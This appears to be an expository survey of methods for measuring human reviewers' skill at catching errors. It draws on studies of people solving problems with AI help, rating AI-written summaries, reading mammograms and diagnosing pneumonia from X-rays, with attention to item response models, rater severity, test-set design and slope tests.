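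The time experts take on a case is probably most useful as a first estimate of its difficulty, which the reviewers' verdicts can then adjust. If the adjustments are small, expert time is a fair guide to what these reviewers find hard. Cases that experts finish quickly but these reviewers find very hard are worth examining for a persuasive error or for specialist knowledge the reviewers lack.

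## Two studies that fit these models to people judging or using AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) uses item response theory to estimate how well people solve problems with an AI's help. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) uses it to score AI-written summaries from human ratings, correcting for the fact that some raters are harsher than others. Neither study was designed to measure how well people catch an AI's errors, but both have roughly the kind of data needed to do so.

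### Solving problems alone and with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann analyzed answers from 667 people who solved reasoning problems alone and with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Their data probably come from the experiment in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which used the same two models and the same subjects.

Chang and colleagues took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios from MMLU, a standard AI test. Each participant received 12 questions on one subject and answered three alone and nine after chatting with the AI. About half of the participants also had to try those nine alone first. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer.

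The questions came in 33 fixed batches of 12, and people with different batches had no questions in common. This is the same problem as with the two hospitals, but Chang and colleagues assigned the batches at random, so the average ability of the people given each batch should be similar. It will not be identical, because only about 20 people answered each batch.

Riedl and Weidmann fit a model in which each question has a difficulty and each person has two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with the AI. They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. People with high solo ability still did best overall, but those with low solo ability gained the most.

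The raw gains in ChatBench are smaller. Among people who had tried the questions alone first, average accuracy across all 396 questions was about 20 percentage points higher with GPT-4o and 12 points higher with Llama. Both sets of figures can be right because an item response model often expresses the gain for a typical person on a typical question, where there is a lot of room to improve, while the raw average includes questions that nearly everyone gets right anyway. The gain also varied by subject, and on moral scenarios people did slightly worse with Llama than alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

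The evidence that θ and κ are different abilities comes from comparing how well different models predict people's answers. In a later version of the analysis, reported in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), using separate abilities improved the prediction score by 50.9, about five times the standard error of 10.2. This is strong evidence that one number per person is not enough, but weaker evidence that the two abilities are far apart, because the score is a total over thousands of answers and a small improvement on each one adds up.

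Riedl and Weidmann also looked at theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks. People who were better at this did better with the AI but no better alone. The AI's responses also improved when a person did more perspective-taking than usual. The perspective-taking may not have caused this, since someone who understands a particular question well may both explain it better and get a better response.

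Riedl and Rosas report that access to the AI brought no benefit to people whose theory of mind was zero. Their estimate is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, so it is compatible with a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

### Does κ measure error catching?

Riedl and Weidmann estimate κ from whether people's final answers were correct. A person can get there by already knowing the answer, by asking the AI good questions and accepting what it says, or by noticing that the AI is wrong. Suppose three people each answer 100 questions with an AI's help:

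| | AI's answer was right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Checks the answers | 80 | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| Asks better questions, accepts everything | 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |

If the questions were equally difficult, the first two people would have the same κ, although one corrects half of the AI's errors and the other corrects none. The third would have the highest κ without catching any errors.

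Deference could also explain why people with low solo ability gained the most. If everyone copied the AI, they would all score about the same, so those who started lowest would gain the most.

Riedl and Rosas argue that copying can't be the whole explanation. They point to questions that the AI could not solve alone, where people still did better with it than without it, by 0.80 (with an interval from 0.59 to 1.01). If this is in log-odds, the usual unit for such models, someone with a 30% chance of being right alone would have about a 49% chance with the AI. People who gained more on these questions also tended to gain more on the ones the AI could solve, with a correlation of 0.80. If people were merely copying, Riedl and Rosas would expect the gains to be confined to questions the AI could solve. (Riedl is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent reading.)

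But an AI that fails a question alone may still answer it correctly in a conversation. Chang and colleagues examined questions that each model got right less than 10% of the time over 50 attempts. Among the conversations where people still reached the correct answer, GPT-4o had given it to them in 49% and Llama in 43%. In these, the person had elicited the correct answer from the AI and accepted it. The remaining conversations include some where the person caught the AI's error, but also some where the person guessed correctly among four options or the AI never gave a clear answer.

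How the AI is tested on its own also matters. Llama got 43% of the elementary mathematics questions right when it could reply only with a letter, and 88% when it could write freely. A question could therefore count as unsolvable on the letter-only test but be easy for the same model in a chat. The correlation of 0.80 is also inconclusive, because someone who asks the AI good questions would probably gain on both kinds of test question.

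Other results from ChatBench suggest that much of the benefit comes from getting good answers out of the AI. In a pilot with 60 people, 66 answers changed from wrong to right after a chat, and 63 of the new answers matched the AI's. This suggests that people rarely improved on their own answers except by adopting the AI's. The count leaves out people who were right from the start and resisted bad advice, so it doesn't measure how often people caught the AI's errors.

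Chang and colleagues also looked at over 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%, so most of the failures did not involve someone rejecting good advice. In most of the conversations, the person's first real message was not a close rewording of the question, and it often left out something the AI needed. Chang and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, which probably made skill at asking matter more than in ordinary use.

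So κ seems to largely measure how well people get answers from an AI, with some unknown contribution from error catching. To separate the two, an evaluator needs to know the AI's last answer in each conversation and whether the person accepted it, and can then work out each person's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Rejecting a wrong answer should count as a catch even if the person then chooses another wrong option, because someone can notice an error without knowing the correct answer.

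Chang and colleagues report part of this, namely how often the AI's last answer was wrong but the person's was right. They found this was more common with Llama than with GPT-4o. But this is a share of all conversations, and Llama makes more errors, so the figure would be higher for Llama even if people were equally good at catching both models' mistakes.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI teammates, separately reports over-reliance (failing to reject bad advice) and under-reliance (failing to use good advice). A score based only on final answers would not distinguish the two. The study also sorts the questions by whether people or AI find them harder. When one AI agreed with a person's wrong answer and another gave the right one, under-reliance rose to 64.5%.

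### Adjusting ratings for harsh and cautious raters

Human ratings are a common way to compare AI models, but a model may get low ratings because its outputs are poor or because its raters are harsh. To separate these causes, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the many-facet Rasch model, with an AI output in place of the student's essay.

Their data come from an OpenAI project that compared 19 sources of news article summaries: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

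The model estimates each rater's severity and their centrality, which is a tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. The opposite tendency, to use the ends, is called extremity. Centrality is measured by how much better a summary must be for the rater to move up from each score to the next. If these steps are large, the rater gives a 7 only to an outstanding summary, a 1 only to a dreadful one, and a middling score to almost everything else.

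Three raters were consistently lenient, and three others tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also showed strong centrality.

Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking considerably. On raw average scores, T5 was the best language model, a model trained on news summaries came second, and a model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback came third. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted an item response model without terms for the raters, the human-feedback model moved up to second. When they included the rater terms, it and a smaller human-feedback model ranked above all the other models, including T5, and above the summaries written by people. Models with no training in summarization stayed near the bottom in all three rankings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the rise of the larger human-feedback model to severe raters who kept to the middle of the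 scale, particularly rater 10.

The new ranking is open to doubt because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh rater should therefore have lowered every source's average by a similar amount, so correcting for severity alone should not reorder the sources much. Correcting for centrality could have more effect, as could the move from a 7-point scale to log-odds, which stretches differences near the top.

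Some of the change may also come from how Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model. They could not estimate a single model covering all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate one to each, and each fit needs its own zero point. If each sets the average severity of its raters to zero, comparing the results assumes that every source had equally harsh raters, which is the assumption the adjustment was meant to remove. Separate fits also have less overlap between raters. At least two people rated 371 of the summaries, or about 20 per source, which is very few for connecting up to 15 raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept. A sensible next step would be to have new raters score a random sample of summaries from the sources that changed places.

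### What each study would need

Riedl and Weidmann estimate people's abilities, adjusting for question difficulty. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimate the quality of AI outputs, adjusting for raters' habits. Engelhard, Wang and Wind scored essay markers' verdicts against a reference answer, but neither of these two studies does the same for people's verdicts on an AI's output.

In the first study, recording whether people accepted each AI answer would not be enough to estimate what share of errors each person catches, because participants saw too few errors. When GPT-4o could write freely, it got 99% of elementary mathematics questions right, 85% of high-school ones and 73% of college ones. At those rates, a participant with nine mathematics questions would see about one wrong answer. GPT-4o got 97% of physics questions right, so only about one participant in four would see any wrong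 answers in that subject. Errors were probably more common in real conversations, but still far too rare for this estimate.

Free conversation also exposes each person to a different set of errors. Someone who asks clear questions will get fewer wrong answers, but those may be harder to spot. Their catch rate could be lower than that of someone who asks vague questions and gets obviously wrong answers. An evaluator could avoid this by showing everyone the same saved conversations, some ending in right answers and some in wrong ones, and asking them to accept or reject each answer. A separate task with live conversations could still measure how well people ask questions.

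The second study is closer to measuring error catching than it looks, because its factual accuracy scale works almost like a flag for errors. Under the instructions, raters could give a summary at most 5 if it contained anything, however small, that was not in the article, and could give a 7 only if it had no incorrect or misleading statements. A rater who gave a 7 to a summary with an invented detail therefore missed an error.

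Most raters gave a lot of 7s for accuracy. The summaries may have been accurate, or the raters may not have noticed what was wrong with them. When two people rated the same summary, 22.6% of the time their accuracy scores differed by at least two points. If one gives a 7 and the other a 5, either the first missed an error or the second saw one that wasn't there. Someone would have to check the summary against the article to find out which.

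The correction for severity can't do this, and it may hide the best reviewers. A rater who notices invented details that others miss will give lower accuracy scores, and the model will adjust for these as if they were due to severity. The raters with high severity estimates may have been harsh, observant or both. With expert fact-checks as reference answers, an evaluator could count an accuracy score of 5 or below as a flag and calculate each rater's catch rate and false-alarm rate, which would help to tell harsh raters from observant ones.

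## Mammogram readers: everyone reads the same test cases

Breast screening programs already score reviewers against reference answers on shared cases. Their readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. A missed cancer is an uncaught error, and a needless recall is a false alarm. Identifying a weak reader from clinical work alone can take years because cancers are rare. About seven women in 1,000 have one, according to Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*. Someone who reads 2,000 mammograms a year, the Australian minimum, therefore sees about 14 cancers. A test set can show that reader 20 cancers in about two hours.

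### How the test sets work

Australia's test is the BreastScreen Reader Assessment Strategy (BREAST). *Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) describes sets of 60 cases shown in random order. Twenty have a biopsy-proven cancer, and 40 are normal, confirmed by a clear result two years later. Readers mark anything suspicious and rate it from 2 (benign) to 5 (malignant), and an unmarked case scores 1. A rating of 3 or more counts as a flag. The ratings are also used to plot an ROC curve.

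Britain's scheme, PERFORMS, is compulsory for screening readers and offers 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*). The organizers choose difficult cases with a panel of experienced radiologists. Pathology confirms the cancers, and three years of follow-up confirm the rest.

Both schemes ask readers where the cancer is, because a reader can recall a woman who has cancer after flagging the wrong spot. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, analyzed results from 1,258 readers across ten PERFORMS sets. The average reader recalled 87.5% of the breasts that contained cancer, but correctly located and flagged 83.2% of the cancers.

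A biopsy is a more reliable reference answer than a senior colleague's opinion. Onega, Anderson and colleagues (2013) point out in *Establishing a gold standard for test sets* that using experts' answers instead means assuming that the experts largely agree. Either way, a cancer can enter a test set only after somebody has found it, so the sets probably contain too few of the cancers that are hardest to see.

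When two groups read the same cases, case mix can't explain a difference between them. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016), 59 new readers and 726 experienced ones read one PERFORMS set. The new readers recalled 73% of the cases that needed recall, and the experienced ones 86%. A different threshold for recall could still explain some of the gap. Chen's text describes the new readers as worse at clearing normal cases, but the printed figures show them as slightly better. This discrepancy hardly affects the estimate of skill, because d′ is about 1.6 or 1.7 for the new readers and 2.1 for the experienced ones in either version.

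### Comparing readers who saw different sets

The largest BREAST study is by Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*. They tested 905 radiologists and breast physicians and grouped them by how many mammograms they read each week:

| Mammograms per week | Readers | Area under ROC curve | Cancers caught | Normal cases cleared |
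|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.70 | 63% | 69% |
| Under 20 | 261 | 0.78 | 76% | 71% |
| 20–50 | 72 | 0.84 | 84% | 71% |
| 51–100 | 113 | 0.85 | 82% | 77% |
| 101–150 | 122 | 0.86 | 85% | 77% |
| 151–200 | 167 | 0.85 | 85% | 77% |
| Over 200 | 157 | 0.87 | 86% | 78% |

Most of the rise in accuracy occurs below 50 mammograms a week. Above that, the catch rate barely changes, but readers raise fewer false alarms. The table can't show that practice causes the improvement, because good readers may choose screening work or get more of it. Readers also reported their own caseloads, a weakness that *Optimum screening mammography NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) finds in most research on reading volume.

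These readers are hard to compare because Gandomkar and colleagues recruited them at nine workshops and gave each workshop its own test set. The raw averages are comparable only if the sets were equally hard or each caseload group was spread evenly across them. For example, readers from New Zealand's screening program had an average area under the curve of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for those from Australia's. If most of the New Zealanders attended the same workshops, their higher average may just reflect easier cases.

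Lewis and colleagues state that the seven BREAST sets in their study were equally difficult. Gandomkar and colleagues instead ranked their nine sets from easiest to hardest, using the scores of five radiologists who had read most or all of them. These radiologists link the sets, much as anchor cases link groups of reviewers. The link is weak because it depends on only five people, and a ranking does not show how much harder one set is than the next.

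The ranking suggests that physical features predict difficulty poorly. The set with the largest cancers, averaging 12.8 mm, was the third hardest, while the set with the smallest, averaging 5.5 mm, was the third easiest.

### Splitting the variation between readers and cases

Radiology researchers handle these problems with multi-reader multi-case analysis. They treat the readers as a random sample of all readers and the cases as a random sample of all cases, because they want conclusions that hold for other people and other patients. In its simplest form, the score of reader i on case j is:

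score = overall average + reader effect (i) + case effect (j) + interaction (i, j) + noise

The reader effect is how much better or worse than average someone is across all cases. The case effect is how much easier or harder than average a case is across all readers. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular reader does on a particular case than those two effects predict. If everyone reads every case once, the analyst can estimate the spread of the reader and case effects, but can't separate the interaction from noise, such as a moment's inattention. To separate them, the same people have to read the same cases again.

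Suppose readers catch 80% of cancers on average. The variance of a single verdict, scored 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Say that 0.005 of this comes from readers, 0.055 from cases, and 0.10 from interaction and noise together. If the people or groups compared are equally skilled, the typical gap between their catch rates (one standard deviation) is then:

| | Same 20 cancers | Different sets of 20 cancers |
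|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 10 points | 12 points |
| Two groups of 100 readers | 1 point | 7.5 points |

Using the same cases helps only a little when comparing two individuals, because interaction and noise account for most of the gap between their scores. It makes a very large difference when comparing two large groups, because interaction and noise average out over 100 people, while a hard set of cases lowers all their scores together. Workshops would therefore need more cases, or the same cases, to be comparable, and recruiting more people to each one would do almost nothing to help.

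The numbers of readers and images needed are hard to calculate by formula, so Pepe, Urban, Rutter and Longton simulate the whole study, with readers who vary in accuracy and images that vary in difficulty. Their 1997 design paper appears in *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques* (Rutter, 1999). They also prefer catch rates and false-alarm rates to the area under the ROC curve. Moving a cancer's rating from 4 to 5 can increase the area even though the woman gets a biopsy either way.

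A large interaction between reader and case limits what a single skill score can mean. A longer test will average out an interaction that is scattered at random over cases, but if the interaction follows the type of case, the score depends on the mix of types in the test. In the BREAST study, the number of cancers that appeared as calcifications (small specks of calcium) ranged from none to seven of the 20 in each set. Suppose one reader catches 65% of calcifications and 95% of other cancers, while another catches 85% of both. They would score about the same on the set with seven calcifications, but the first would be ten points ahead on the set with none.

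### What makes a mammogram difficult

A simple measure of a case's difficulty is the share of readers who get it wrong. Siviengphanom, Gandomkar and colleagues (2023), in *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases*, calculated this for 361 normal mammograms from nine BREAST sets, using verdicts from 537 readers. They then tried to predict difficulty from the images alone, using 34 measurements of brightness and texture. Given one mammogram from the hardest third and one from the easiest third, their model would identify the harder one about 71% of the time. They left out the middle third, so the model would probably do worse on a full range of cases.

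Breast density, which test designers often use to choose normal cases, made no significant difference to difficulty, so test sets matched on density may still not be equally hard.

The error rates are hard to compare across sets because different people read different sets, and the number of readers per set ranged from 33 to 206. If 40% of one group misread a mammogram, a more skilled group might have had an error rate of 25% on it. An item response model could adjust for this if enough readers had completed several sets.

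Difficulty also depends on who is reading. Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues (2023), in *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*, gave the same 60 cases to 20 radiologists from an Asian country and 16 from a Pacific one, and measured difficulty separately for each group. Image features were better at predicting which normal cases would cause false alarms for the Asian group (an average area under the curve of 0.90) than for the Pacific group (0.75). They also cite earlier research in which Vietnamese radiologists tended to miss star-shaped cancers, while Australian ones had trouble with vague areas of density. The study included only 20 cancers, so it is weak evidence about which cancers each group finds hard, but it gives reason to doubt that one difficulty scale suits readers with different training.

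### Measuring performance in the clinic

Test scores are most useful if they predict clinical performance, but clinical performance is hard to measure because nobody knows at the time how many cancers a reader has missed. British screening services therefore use the standardized detection ratio, which is the number of invasive cancers found divided by the number expected in women of the same ages. The expected number comes from detection rates in a large Swedish screening trial.

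Suppose a reader screens 3,000 younger women and 2,000 older women, with expected rates of 5 and 9 cancers per 1,000. The expected total is 15 + 18 = 33. If the reader finds 36, the ratio of found to expected cancers is 1.09. Chance alone makes this ratio very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.76 to 1.51.

The ratio adjusts for how many cancers are likely to be present, but not for how hard they are to see. Like any ratio of observed to expected catches, it also leaves out false alarms, so screening services need to look at recall rates too.

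### Do test scores predict clinical work?

Rutter and Taplin compared the clinical results of 27 American mammogram readers with their results on a test of 113 cases, 30 with cancer. Rutter includes an early version of their analysis, in which the correlation between test accuracy and clinical accuracy was −0.03, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.45. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) report in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* that the published version found a moderate correlation of 0.41 for specificity, the share of normal cases cleared, but no clear correlation for sensitivity.

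The clinical figures were too noisy to answer the question. Each reader's clinical cases included between 1 and 32 cancers, and the reader with only one cancer case had a sensitivity of 100%.

Miglioretti and colleagues tested 83 radiologists with five sets that contained 15 or 30 cancers and differed in difficulty. Across all the sets, the correlation between test and clinical sensitivity was only 0.15 and not statistically significant. It was 0.46 (interval 0.16 to 0.69) in the two harder sets with 15 cancers, but near zero in the two sets with 30 cancers, one of which was also hard. Hard cancers would plausibly be more informative, because nearly everyone catches the obvious ones. However, only 26 of the radiologists who took the 30-cancer sets had seen enough cancers in clinical practice to be included, so the contrast could be due to chance.

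Noise also limits how high these correlations can be. The radiologists' clinical records included an average of 26 cancers each. If true sensitivity varies between radiologists by about eight points (one standard deviation), and a test has 15 cancers, the observed correlation would be only about 0.5 even if test skill and clinical skill matched perfectly. So 0.46 may reflect a strong relationship obscured by the small number of cancers, although the data can't confirm this.

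The same study shows why a test score should not be read as a clinical error rate. In the clinic, the radiologists cleared 91% of women without cancer, but on the test sets they cleared only 62% to 69%. The doctors who had originally read those test mammograms in the clinic had cleared 47% to 62% of the women without cancer. The test cases were probably harder, though the original doctors' figure would also be low if the test designers had favored cancer-free cases that those doctors had recalled.

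Soh and colleagues avoided this problem by having ten expert readers re-read 200 of their own clinical cases under test conditions. Agreement with their original verdicts was 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When five other experts read one set twice under identical conditions, their two readings agreed at 0.77, so most of the disagreement between clinic and test was inconsistency that occurs even when conditions stay the same.

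Sensitivity appeared higher on the test than in the clinic, but the difference was not significant, and the choice of cases could have produced it. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. Some of those misses were probably lapses that the reader would not repeat. A reader who normally catches most cancers should therefore do better on a second reading, whether in a test or in the clinic.

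People may also read differently when they know that no patient depends on the answer, which researchers call the laboratory effect. Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory after reading them in the clinic. Miglioretti and colleagues report that the radiologists did better and varied less in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest this was partly because computer-aided diagnosis was sometimes available in the clinic but not in the laboratory. The direction of the laboratory effect is therefore unclear. Test sets also contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, which can change how readily people recall patients.

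A correlation with clinical results can also come from a reader's threshold for calling a case positive, instead of from skill. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers. They compared each reader's clinical detection rate in the two years before and the two years after the year of their first BREAST test. The change in detection rate had a correlation of 0.69 with test sensitivity and −0.53 with specificity, but only 0.07 with the area under the ROC curve.

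We would expect this if the readers whose detection rates rose flagged cases more readily. Their median sensitivity on the test was 92.5% and their median specificity 66.5%, compared with 85% and 83% for the other readers. Those figures give a d′ of about 1.9 for the readers who improved and 2.0 for those who didn't, so the two groups were about equally good at telling cancers from normal cases. The readers who improved had a lower threshold for flagging (c = −0.51, compared with −0.04). They also started with lower detection rates, so some of their gain may be a return to their usual level after two unlucky years.

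*Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence of a link with skill. It compared the test scores and clinical records of 447 British readers. Readers who did well in the clinic on both detection and recall had a significantly larger area under the curve on PERFORMS than those who did poorly on both. Test sets may be most useful for finding very weak readers. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) found that 2.7% of participants in an international screening trial had extremely low cancer detection. A screening service could check these readers' clinical work first.

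### The same patients with and without AI

Shared cases can also show how an AI changes a reader's judgment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised in 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but clinical history did.

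*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) describes the experiment's three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, 15 in each of four conditions (with or without AI, and with or without the patient's history), and saw each patient only once (*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, 2026). Another 33 radiologists read every patient's X-rays in all four conditions, in separate sessions and varying orders. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it, so any improvement could have come from the second look.

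When the same radiologist judges the same patient twice and gives different answers, case difficulty can't explain the difference. Inconsistency or memory still can, but their effects should largely average out if the order varies. The researchers can then compare how far radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction with how far they should have moved.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own readings. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction each favor it by 3 to 1. If the two were independent, the combined odds would be 9 to 1, or 90%. If both are based on the same shadow on the X-ray, the odds should stay close to 3 to 1, or 75%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes,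 it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

Martin later analyzed all 227 radiologists and found average accuracy of 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more from it, as did those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy. Chance alone could produce the first pattern, because a radiologist who was unlucky without AI would look both less able and more improved. Martin avoided this by measuring each radiologist's ability on other patients. Both patterns held in the two designs that repeated the same patients, but the confidence pattern was significant in only some versions of the analysis.

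These accuracy figures do not show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors, because they cover 15 possible findings per patient, both present and absent, and combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The reference answer is the average opinion of five expert radiologists, not a biopsy. Scoring radiologists separately on the AI's correct and incorrect predictions, using patients that many colleagues also judged, would show how often they caught its errors.

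More recent AI systems can outperform the average reader on shared cases. On 600 PERFORMS cases, Taib and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.94 for a commercial AI and 0.88 for human readers. The AI's maker, Lunit, funded the study but had no part in producing it. Radiologists may also come to trust an AI more as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The scans also differed each year, so to tell these explanations apart, the hospitals would need to show radiologists the same scans again, including some the AI got wrong.

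## Emergency X-rays and bail decisions: cases assigned at random

Evaluators can compare reviewers by giving them the same test cases, but people may behave differently in a test than at work. At work, each case usually goes to only one reviewer, so there is no second verdict to compare. Evaluators can still compare reviewers if cases are assigned at random, because each reviewer then gets the same expected mix of easy and hard cases.

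Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used this idea to study how well radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. Their data cover 4,663,840 X-rays and 3,199 radiologists in emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration.

### Was the assignment really random?

In these departments, an X-ray typically goes to whichever radiologist is on call. Patients may be sicker at night, and some hospitals have sicker patients than others, so Chan and colleagues adjust for the hour, weekday, month and location of each visit. After that adjustment, which radiologist reads an X-ray should depend on the order in which patients happen to arrive.

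Even random assignment leaves some differences in case mix. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a radiologist with 1,458 patients (the average here) will see about 73 cases, typically give or take about eight by chance. These differences make it risky to compare two radiologists, but matter much less for a pattern across thousands.

To check whether X-rays were assigned to radiologists at random, Chan and colleagues tested what they could predict from 77 details about each patient and X-ray order, such as age, temperature, earlier illnesses and the habits of the doctor who ordered the X-ray. They measured this with an F-statistic, which would be around 1 if the details predicted nothing. The details strongly predicted whether the patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia (F-statistic of 608), but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed pneumonia often (F-statistic of 2.28).

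That is still more than chance would produce. At some locations, certain radiologists read chest X-rays only when the regular radiologists are unavailable, and at others, patients and radiologists may sort themselves between buildings. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated their main analysis at the 44 of 104 locations where patients' ages did not differ detectably between radiologists. The F-statistic at these locations was 1.40, even though they were chosen by age alone.

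### The slope test

Chan and colleagues observe two rates for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate, P, is the share of patients who receive a pneumonia diagnosis. The miss rate, FN (for false negatives), is the share of all patients who go home with undiagnosed pneumonia. It differs from the share of pneumonia cases missed, which is one minus the catch rate.

If S is the prevalence of pneumonia, the share of patients correctly diagnosed (TP, for true positives) and the share wrongly diagnosed (FP, for false positives) follow by subtraction:

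TP = S − FN

FP = P − TP

Suppose that 5% of patients have pneumonia. Radiologist A diagnoses 10% of patients and misses 0.5%, while radiologist B diagnoses 12% and misses 1.2%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 100 | 120 |
| Missed | 5 | 12 |
| Correctly diagnosed | 45 | 38 |
| Wrongly diagnosed | 55 | 82 |

B makes 20 more diagnoses than A but finds seven fewer cases of pneumonia. If B had A's skill and a lower threshold for diagnosis, B would have found at least as many cases as A.

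The test turns this into a slope, the difference in miss rates divided by the difference in diagnosis rates. Two equally skilled radiologists are on the same ROC curve, so the one who diagnoses more must have at least as many correct diagnoses and at least as many wrong ones. The slope is −1 if all the extra diagnoses are correct, since each one prevents a miss, 0 if they are all wrong, since none does, and in between for any mixture. For A and B the slope is (1.2 − 0.5) / (12 − 10) = +0.35, so they can't be equally skilled.

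We don't need to know the prevalence to reach this conclusion. If it were 3% instead of 5%, each radiologist would have 20 fewer correct diagnoses and 20 more wrong ones, but B would still have seven fewer correct diagnoses and 27 more wrong ones than A. The prevalence only has to be the same for both radiologists, which random assignment provides.

A slope below −1 also shows a difference in skill, but the radiologist who diagnoses more is the more skilled one. Suppose radiologist C diagnoses 9% of patients and misses cases in another 2.5%. Per 1,000 patients, A makes 10 more diagnoses than C but catches 20 more cases, so A must also have 10 fewer false alarms. If the slope is between −1 and 0, the test can't show whether the two radiologists differ in skill.

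Without random assignment, the test can fail. In *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary of the research for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, Chan and colleagues warn that a radiologist who receives sicker patients may both diagnose more cases and miss more than an equally skilled colleague. In the example, B could be as skilled as A if at least 79 of every 1,000 of B's patients had pneumonia, instead of 50. The test's reliability therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that the two groups of patients are alike.

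### Radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more

Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one between 12 hours and ten days after the X-ray. For each patient, they measured how often the assigned radiologist diagnosed pneumonia in other patients. Including the patient's own diagnosis would distort the comparison, because a patient the radiologist diagnosed with pneumonia cannot, by definition, be a miss.

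The slope was +0.29, with a standard error of 0.03. A radiologist who diagnosed ten more people per 1,000 patients also missed about three more. If skill varied but was unrelated to how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia, the average slope would be between −1 and 0. The positive slope therefore shows that radiologists who diagnosed more were, on average, less skilled.

Differences between patients seem too small to explain this. When Chan and colleagues replaced actual misses with misses predicted from patients' recorded details, the slope was +0.10. At the 44 better-balanced locations, the slope for predicted misses was +0.02, while the slope for actual misses was +0.34, higher than in the full data. They also adjusted for all 1,024 combinations of ten groups of patient details, and none brought the slope close to zero. Unrecorded differences could still matter, but they would have to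 be large and unrelated to almost everything in the medical record.

Many economists use random assignment to estimate the effect of a decision by comparing people assigned to strict and lenient decision-makers. The usual version of this method assumes that all decision-makers would rank cases in the same order. If applied to these X-rays, the method would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with untreated pneumonia.

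### How much skill varied

The slope test shows that skill differs, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the differences, Chan and colleagues use a version of signal detection theory in which skill is the correlation between how ill a patient is and how ill the radiologist perceives them to be. A correlation of 0 would mean guessing, and 1 would mean perfect perception. The radiologist's threshold for diagnosing a patient depends on how they weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of an unnecessary diagnosis.

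The average correlation was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist acted as though a miss was 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio varied less, from 5.6 to 7.9 between the same percentiles.

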